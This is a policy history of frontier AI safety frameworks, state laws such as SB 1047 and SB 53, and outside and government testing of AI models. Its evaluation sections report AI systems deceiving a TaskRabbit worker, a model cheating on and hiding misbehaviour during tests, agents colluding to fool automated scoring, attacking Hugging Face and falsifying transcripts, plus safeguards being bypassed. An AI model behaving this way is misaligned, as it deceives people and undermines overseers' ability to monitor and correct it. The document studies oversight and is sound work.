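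ARC Evals' post already mentions Donelan's interest in the idea, so it came too late to have prompted the request. The idea more likely reached the government through private conversations. The government says it worked with research institutes, companies and civil society while writing the guide. Without ARC Evals, Britain would probably still have asked for safety policies, since most of the areas it asked about came from the White House commitments, but it would have been less likely to include thresholds and pauses.

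### The promise at Seoul

On 21 May 2024, at the next summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the following summit, in Paris in February 2025. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, traces the commitments to the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted.

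*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced by AGORA, calls for each company to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. The company must explain how it chose the thresholds, preferably with input from its home government, and assess how close its models are to reaching them. If it can't keep a risk below the threshold, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

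The promise to stop is weaker than it sounds, because the company sets the threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it. The text also allows companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to change if they publish their reasons. The promise is in paragraph IV, so on a literal reading a company could drop it and still comply with the agreement by explaining why. Asked when Britain would make commitments mandatory, the technology department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

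METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in a version from soon after the deadline, shows how the sixteen had done:

| Outcome | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (a draft) |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing governance), Samsung Electronics (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
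| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, was stricter. It judged that ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, had failed to meet every part of the promise, and it graded no company above a B-minus. Four more companies signed later. By late 2025, eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had still not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

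The deadline had an effect. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) listed four companies with frameworks, and a few months later METR's list had eleven. Some of the seven newcomers might have published anyway, but several published in the week of the deadline, which is hard to explain without it.

Twelve company frameworks scored poorly against risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). A company that copied the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54%, three times the median. The paper also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. Some frameworks allowed companies to back out of their commitments. Google's February 2025 version warned that its adoption of the protocols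 might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones, and Anthropic made a similar argument a year later. By July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, thought that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

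### SB 1047 and the veto

California's legislature had meanwhile tried to make the promises binding. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. California bills can have outside "sponsors", who usually help write the bill and lobby for it. SB 1047 had three nonprofit sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a research group concerned with extinction risk; Encode Justice, a youth-led campaign on AI; and Economic Security California Action, which works mainly on economic policy.

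The bill covered models that exceeded a compute threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the June 2024 version would have required a developer, before training, to secure the model, be able to shut it down completely and write a "safety and security protocol" naming its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. An independent auditor would have checked compliance, and a new state board would have overseen the regulatory system.

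The committee defended SB 1047 as modest, partly because its risk assessments resembled "procedures these developers already claim to implement". The bill's protocol did resemble those procedures, but the bill would also have let the attorney general take developers to court, which no state official can do over a framework a lab writes for itself.

The bill also borrowed its definition of a computing cluster from Biden's executive order, with the same capacity, 10²⁰ operations a second, and the same network speed, 100 gigabits a second. The order used the definition to require reports on clusters. The bill would have used it to require know-your-customer checks, including on American customers.

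Brice (2024) reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that the technology industry lobbied hard against the bill. Critics included OpenAI, Anthropic, the state Chamber of Commerce and the Democrats Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, according to a news story carried by TechYes. Wiener replaced possible criminal penalties with civil ones, narrowed the attorney general's powers and thanked Anthropic for helping refine the text. Anthropic's chief executive then wrote to the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed it and wanted federal rules instead.

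Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model and lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis" of where AI was heading. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

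The complaint about size can't have been decisive, because a year later Newsom signed a law with the same 10²⁶ threshold. That law imposed lighter duties, and by then he could cite a report he had commissioned.

### The working group and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom set up the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. The think tank had just published Karnofsky's paper on if-then commitments. The group published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version in June, recommending more transparency, outside assessment, incident reporting and whistleblower protections.

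Wiener's next bill, SB 53, had begun that year as a measure on whistleblowers and CalCompute, a public computing cluster. In July, after the report came out, he added a duty to publish safety protocols. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the bill as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations, and its text supports that description. The draft report had listed three things to consider when choosing a threshold: how early a developer can know it applies, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. The July bill directed the attorney general to weigh the same three when updating its definition of a large developer, and used the phrase "external verifiability".

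LawAI had a smaller effect, if any. In April, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) urged the group in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* to stress regular updating, noting that the final SB 1047 adjusted its threshold only for inflation. The July bill contained an updating power, but so had an earlier version of SB 1047, so Wiener's office had little need for the advice. The signed law weakened this power, so that a state department now only recommends changes to the legislature. LawAI also wanted protection for whistleblowers who report dangers even if those dangers break no company policy, but it cited SB 53 as a bill that already provided this.

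Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The table compares the two.

| SB 1047 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|
| Write and follow a safety protocol | Kept, as a published "frontier AI framework", for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Protect the model against theft | Weakened: the framework describes the company's security |
| Assess the risks before release | Weakened: the company publishes a summary of whatever assessments it made |
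| Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Cut |
| Be able to shut the model down | Cut |
| Hire independent auditors | Cut, though the July committee amendments would have required audits from 2030 |
| Operators of large clusters check their customers | Cut |
| A state board for frontier models | Cut |
| Report safety incidents to the state | Kept, with a longer deadline |
| Protect whistleblowers | Kept |
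| Plan a public computing cluster | Kept |
| Fines of up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | Cut to at most $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $100 million in compute, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53. In his *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz thought the bill mainly added transparency to existing law, because a developer would have to publish its protocol and follow it. If he was right, SB 53 kept the most valuable part of the earlier bill.

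Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. Anthropic, which had criticised SB 1047 and then given it qualified support, endorsed SB 53 before the final vote.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and that version was closer to SB 1047. It required a safety protocol and banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same amounts that SB 1047's percentages would give for a model that cost $100 million to train.

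Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, which passed them in 2026. The amendments replaced much of the text with language close to California's, removed the release ban, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a shorter deadline than California for reporting incidents and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

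### Publishing a framework and setting its content

California and New York now require large developers to write a framework, publish it and follow it. Their laws list the topics a framework must cover, including the company's capability thresholds, but no official can reject a threshold for being too high. Under the bans on release in SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act, a court could have found a developer in breach even if it had followed its own protocol. The EU's rules are also stricter than the current state laws, requiring providers of the most powerful models to evaluate and reduce risks regardless of their own policies.

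Suppose one lab's framework promises that if a model passes half of a set of hacking tests, the lab will stop training until its security meets a stated standard. Another lab's framework names the same threshold but promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards". If both models pass half the tests and both labs keep training, the first lab has broken California law, but the second probably hasn't. The law therefore gives labs a reason to promise less. LawAI's staff had raised the same worry about whistleblower protections, warning that if the law protected only people who reported breaches of company policy, companies would write weaker policies.

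The first lab can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect.

The duty still has some force. A lab now risks a fine if it ignores its framework or makes false statements about catastrophic risk, and employees who report either violation have legal protection. Even vague promises are public, so journalists, customers and legislators can compare them. Legislators can also draw on them if they later decide to set the frameworks' content themselves.

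### Whose ideas survived

At Bletchley in 2023, Amodei called responsible scaling policies a prototype for regulation and said he hoped governments would turn the best parts of them into "well-crafted testing and auditing regimes". California and New York later passed laws that require AI developers to write and publish safety policies but do not require independent audits.

ARC Evals and Anthropic were first with the idea behind the framework duty, and the thresholds and safeguards in SB 53 match their scheme, though by 2025 a drafter could have taken both from any of a dozen company documents or from the Seoul text. Access to policymakers is clearest in California, where nonprofits sponsored both bills and the president of a think tank helped lead the governor's working group. Opponents and labs had access too. The law kept almost nothing beyond what the leading labs already did or had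 said they would do, and the provisions that would have constrained them most were dropped.

California might well have had no frontier AI law by 2025 without the nonprofit sponsors, because the veto of their first bill led to the working group, whose report led to the duty in SB 53 to publish a safety framework. If the labs had not already had such frameworks, Wiener could probably still have passed the parts on whistleblowers and public computing, but the publication duty would have been much harder to pass.

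## Outside testing of models before and after release

The California and New York laws still let labs judge their own models. Third-party evaluation, or testing by a body other than the developer, would reduce that freedom. This practice predates the frameworks. ARC Evals tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023, six months before Anthropic published its scaling policy. By November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both agreed to let outside researchers work inside their companies, though on very different terms.

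### The GPT-4 test

OpenAI brought in experts to look for dangers in GPT-4, and it asked the Alignment Research Center (ARC), then the home of ARC Evals, to test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether such a program, given a cloud account and a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and become more robust.

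ARC tested early versions of GPT-4 on parts of the task of replicating themselves, such as installing another language model on a new server and hiring people online for simple jobs. It concluded that these versions were ineffective at replicating themselves, which OpenAI called a preliminary result. ARC did not have the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, and it couldn't fine-tune the model. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the released version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge that version. In its account of the test, OpenAI did not say how long ARC had.

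ARC Evals later compared an early version of GPT-4 with the released one on a small set of tasks in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), and the released model completed a few more. OpenAI had trained it further to be more helpful and less harmful, which may also have made it slightly better at acting alone. Finding no dangerous abilities in an early version therefore doesn't guarantee that the final version has none.

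In the best-known episode from the test, GPT-4 asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. The model made up that excuse, but it didn't plan the whole episode on its own. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a researcher had suggested and helped with many of the steps.

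### From one test to a routine

Labs publish a system card with a new model to report how they tested it. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) uses ARC Evals' term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for one group of tests, on which GPT-4o scored 0% in 100 trials. The model also failed all ten trials on machine-learning tasks from METR, as ARC Evals was by then called. OpenAI ran these tests itself, so they are evidence that METR's ideas had spread, but not third-party evaluation.

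Outside testers also got early access to later models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it worked with METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and government testing institutes, and reported their findings in system cards "where possible and relevant". That wording left OpenAI to decide what was relevant. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the purpose of such tests as confirming the company's safety claims or adding evidence for them. An auditor would also look for problems the company had made no claims about.

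METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR gives a model software tasks that take skilled people known amounts of time, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5's time horizon in 2025 was about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*.

Less than a year later the method broke down. In June METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard set-up. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of doing the task. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

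| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The upper limit is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. It is that high because METR had no data on several of the longest tasks after it threw out the cheating attempts. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

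METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement. It based this partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI gave it. The conclusion may well be right, but it is not fully independent of OpenAI.

METR was also reassured that OpenAI had caught the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, and had told METR about it. A better-behaved successor could therefore be more worrying, since it might have learned to avoid detection. According to METR, a traditional test before release can't settle the matter, because that takes deep access to a lab's internal systems. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol said far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Someone who can only read the newer model's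 written reasoning can't tell whether it was worse at recognising tests or recognised them without writing this down.

### Who decides what gets published

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications teams to publish its post. Both sides informally understood that this review was only for confidential information, and METR says the review did not change any conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

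A month earlier, METR had worked under better terms on its first Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and review non-public evidence about whether the companies could control their AI agents. METR gave each company a private report. The companies could choose which confidential evidence went into the public version, but they had no editorial control.

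A tester can review a lab's reasoning instead of its model. Also in May, METR wrote that Anthropic's February Risk Report had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research. The report relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample and the wording of its questions. Anthropic kept inviting METR back, which is a good sign, though it proves little about how a lab would react to a finding that threatened a release.

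### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. On 28 July, METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents. METR wanted investigators to establish what the agents did and why, including whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. The Decoder reported METR's estimate that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The next evening, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, began a two-day visit to OpenAI.

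OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days on site. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it.

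The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. Three people working eight hours a day would have needed 54 days to read them, even at one hour per transcript. The team therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered. The investigators did not examine earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned fixes. OpenAI could remove any non-public information and limited how much of the agents' raw reasoning the team could quote. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

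In an unusually candid footnote to their report, Wijk and colleagues say they knew a harsh one might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in again. This affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Air-crash investigators don't face this problem, because an airline can't refuse to let them in.

### Evaluators with desks

On 12 September Dario Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators inside the labs, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI, with "employee-like access".

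The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. In October Anthropic also gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and access to internal tools, roughly what its own risk assessment teams have. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluator. Evaluators in the bottom tier need Anthropic's permission to publish, while the middle tier has more access and can publish without permission. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier.

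On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with three research groups, METR, Apollo and Transluce, and with Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. The table gives the main terms, as reported by UA.News, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator and lab | What it examines | Main terms |
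|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Anthropic can't block publication, but can remove narrow categories such as customer data |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI can't ask for redactions just because a finding is unfavourable |
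| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | How models work internally during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published findings |

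OpenAI's terms give assessors much less access than employees have. Assessors can't use Slack, where staff talk to one another, and can talk only to employees OpenAI approves in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". Apollo can publish what it hears from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

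OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. This is reasonable for a pilot, which is not what Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's task was "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

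Anthropic's arrangement is stronger, but outsiders still can't fully check the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. In November, after an investigation lasting several months, METR reported that AI capabilities had been advancing at about twice their earlier rate since October 2025 (the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times), probably mostly because AI was doing more of Anthropic's research. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, and METR said that the public version lacked some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk.

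### The accord's external auditor

The accord that AI executives signed with President Trump in September also encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Officials later met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which represented xAI, to set dates. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By then they are also to announce controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January 2027.

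At the start of December, the deadline for hiring an auditor had not passed. OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's September pledge. The White House's milestones set a date for hiring an auditor but do not specify what the auditor must be able to see, so OpenAI can probably meet the accord's terms while breaking Altman's pledge.

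### Audit laws

Illinois has gone further than California and New York by requiring annual independent audits from 2028 under SB 315. The EU Code of Practice also calls for external evaluators in some cases. Labs can no longer decline an audit once the law requires it, but such requirements also create demand for auditors, and there are still very few.

Two California bills of 2025 dealt with who those auditors would be. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given people a way to report misconduct by them. The first version of SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have had the attorney general approve private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI developers, and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by their models. Neither bill became law that year.

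Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, sponsored SB 813. The bill's approach goes back at least to 2019, when Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. Governments would set safety outcomes and license private regulators, who would compete to help companies achieve those outcomes. Clark and Hadfield wanted to require companies to buy this service, whereas SB 813 made certification optional and offered legal protection in return.

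A private body can update its tests faster than a legislature can amend a law. But certifiers who compete for customers have a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Clark and Hadfield propose that the government withdraw a lax regulator's licence. To do that, officials would need to know enough about AI safety to recognise a lax regulator, but the scheme was meant to make up for their lack of that knowledge.

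### Goodwill, conflicts and numbers

Outside evaluators who test models by invitation rely on company staff to talk to them. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, the dismissals probably made other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators, and Balesni says former colleagues are afraid to speak.

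METR defends voluntary work on the grounds that it lets everyone try out methods without "the additional friction of a formalized oversight relationship". In October it published the results of a three-week test that found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems for monitoring its own agents. OpenAI might not have allowed the test if it could have led to a fine, so the argument has some merit. Labs also have security reasons for limiting access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

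An evaluator's conflicts of interest depend on who pays it. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Tom's Guide notes that Accenture does not meet that standard. Goodfire's position is also awkward. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Mowshowitz thinks its project looks like contract work. METR can afford to refuse payment from labs because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, more than most other evaluators could raise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods. These would help when people move between an evaluator and the lab, but not when an evaluator needs the lab's business.

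The shortage of auditors may be the hardest problem to fix. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners regulators station in large banks, but Krell pointed out that banks get whole teams and decades of established procedure. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for. These views are compatible, because six people can find serious problems without being able to certify that no others exist. Several labs also rely on the same few organisations. During 2026 METR tested models for several labs, reviewed Anthropic's reports, investigated incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic,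 and joined both labs' embedded programmes.

### How much came from ARC Evals

ARC Evals was early in testing whether a model could replicate itself, and its test is a likely source for the mention of self-replication in the White House commitments. Those commitments came four months after OpenAI described ARC's test, and they included testing for self-replication, an overlap that METR pointed out in September 2023. OpenAI was among the signatories, and self-replication is an unusual thing to list next to biological weapons and hacking. However, people had worried about self-copying programs for decades. Outside testing in general did not start with ARC, since other experts examined GPT-4 for OpenAI at the same time and companies in many industries hire auditors.

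OpenAI's use of ARC Evals' phrase in the GPT-4o system card is an even closer match. METR also had more direct access than any other originator in this history, because its staff did the testing they were promoting. Without METR, labs would probably still have hired outside testers, since OpenAI was already doing so and governments were asking for tests. But they might have tested mainly for misuse, such as help with weapons, and paid less attention to what a model might do on its own.

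METR has a weaker claim to credit for the embedded evaluators. It argued in January 2025 that testing models only before release was inadequate, and its July 2026 proposal described the access that investigators would need. But Amodei made his proposal two months after the Hugging Face attack, when Anthropic and OpenAI both badly needed to show that someone was watching them. They would probably have promised some form of outside scrutiny without METR's work. That work did make it easier to explain what real access would involve, which helped critics see where OpenAI's version fell short.

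In a 2023 post on scaling policies, ARC Evals called for rules that would later include third-party audits. This is only weak evidence that the post influenced Illinois legislators, because they could have drawn on the much older practice of financial auditing, and SB 1047 had already included audits. Fathom's role is clearer, since it sponsored SB 813 and the bill's licensed private regulators closely resemble those Clark and Hadfield proposed.

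## Government testing institutes in the UK and the US

In November 2023 the British and American governments each announced a public institute to test frontier models, with access to classified knowledge that a nonprofit can't have. Like METR and other outside testers, the institutes depend on the labs' consent, because neither country has a law that makes a lab hand over a model. The British institute grew out of a taskforce that ministers had set up mainly to spread the use of AI. The Trump administration kept the American institute but renamed it.

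### Early proposals

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed that governments build permanent teams to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect people. They argued that deepfakes and facial recognition had caught officials unprepared even though researchers had worked on both in public for years.

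Whittlestone and Clark based part of their proposal on work the US government had already done. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that accuracy varied between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted checks like these to run continuously, since developers keep updating their systems. They also wanted governments to follow progress on standard tests, watch for large concentrations of compute as an early warning, and track AI that can attack or defend software on its own.

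Under Whittlestone and Clark's proposal, governments would set the goals and keep the core data and tools, and could hire universities or companies for some of the work. They recommended starting with small pilot projects because they feared a government would create a "measurement body" with no connection to the officials who make decisions.

In a footnote, they ruled out giving officials privileged access to companies' internal technology. Officials would test only what an ordinary customer could buy, so they could not test a dangerous model before it went on sale.

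In April 2023 Anthropic made a narrower proposal in *An AI Policy Tool for Today*, asking Congress to give NIST another $15 million for measuring AI. This was easy for a lab to request because better measurement by NIST would not by itself restrict what Anthropic could build or sell.

### From taskforce to institute in Britain

The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in March 2023 and gave it an initial £100 million on 24 April. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers modelled it on the taskforce that had secured Britain's Covid vaccines. They wanted it to build "sovereign" national capabilities and spread AI through the economy and public services. Safety was also part of the plan, and Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called safe and reliable AI the greatest capability the country could develop. But the money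 was for infrastructure and public procurement, and the government did not mention testing AI labs' models for dangerous abilities.

Seven weeks later the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, published *A New National Purpose*, a report he presented with William Hague, a former Conservative leader. Blair and Hague (2023) called for a national laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel, to test, understand and control advanced AI. They wanted it to be well funded, free of normal civil service constraints, led by a technical expert and secure enough to contain a dangerous model. Within five years it would form the "brain" of an international regulator, comparable to the agency that oversees nuclear energy. They noted, for scale, that DeepMind had been spending about £1 billion a year.

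Blair and Hague praised the government for creating the Taskforce. They asked for more money and freedom for it, and wanted its leader to report directly to the prime minister, though under the April plan the Taskforce already reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary. They also suggested that labs could pledge to open their models to Sentinel, or that a law could eventually require it. The day before their report came out, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government early or priority access to their models.

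Later in June Sunak made Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chair of the Taskforce. Hogarth had warned in the *Financial Times* that April about a race to build "God-like AI". When the government announced his appointment, he linked the job to the AI safety summit that Britain was to host.

The change of purpose was clear by 7 September, when the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described its mission as building a research team that could evaluate risks from the most advanced AI. Hogarth argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, or companies would be "marking their own homework".

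The Taskforce's advisory board combined AI researchers with security officials. Its members included Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. ARC Evals was among the first partner organisations and agreed to help assess risks "just beyond the frontier" before the summit. The Taskforce also planned to work with RAND, including Jeff Alstott, who would soon ask US senators for a power to hold back unsafe models.

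Hogarth wrote that when he arrived in June, the technology department employed one researcher with frontier AI experience, who had three years of it. Eleven weeks later, his team had more than 50 years of experience between them. His second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, gives the total as 150. Years of experience are a crude measure of a team, but they show how little the government could have tested at the beginning of the summer.

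Sunak announced in a speech on 26 October that Britain would establish an AI safety institute, and the government published the details during the summit in November. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Taskforce became the institute and kept its research team, chair and advisory board. The government promised to maintain the institute's 2024–25 funding level every year until the end of the decade, as long as the need remained. The Taskforce's original job of finding uses for AI in public services went back to the technology department.

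### What an institute does with a model

Testing requires access to models, which in Britain depended on the pledge to Sunak. The government hoped to extend that pledge from the Taskforce to the institute. The Taskforce wanted "deep" access so that its researchers could do more than type questions into a finished product, and it arranged computing power for fine-tuning models and studying how they work internally. In the US, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the government's institute in August 2024 that covered access to major new models before and after release.

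The institute then runs its tests. The British founding paper lists four areas:

- Dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime or with biological and chemical weapons.
- Effects on society, including bias, manipulation and damage to democracy.
- The strength of a system's safeguards, which testers try to break.
- Loss of control, including whether a model can deceive its operators or "autonomously replicate".

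Government testers have an advantage in assessing whether a model could help someone make weapons. A nonprofit can check a model's chemistry against textbooks, but it may not know which detail a weapons programme would find hardest to work out, because that knowledge is secret. For this reason, the UK government argued that only governments could run tests related to national security.

The institute shares its findings with the lab but has no power of its own to stop a launch. Ministers said that the institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and would not be responsible for release decisions. They hoped that companies would respond when officials identified a risk. If testers found two days before a launch that a model could help with a nerve agent, the lab could choose to delay, add safeguards or release the model anyway. The finding would carry more weight if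 the lab had promised in its own framework to hold back such a model.

The institutes publish only some of their results, as the last step of their work. In May 2024 the British institute published tests of five leading models without naming them, and reported that simple tricks could defeat the safeguards of all five. Customers could learn that safeguards were generally weak, but not which product to avoid. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published a joint test of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released four weeks earlier. They reported that testers had got round the model's built-in safeguards in most cases.

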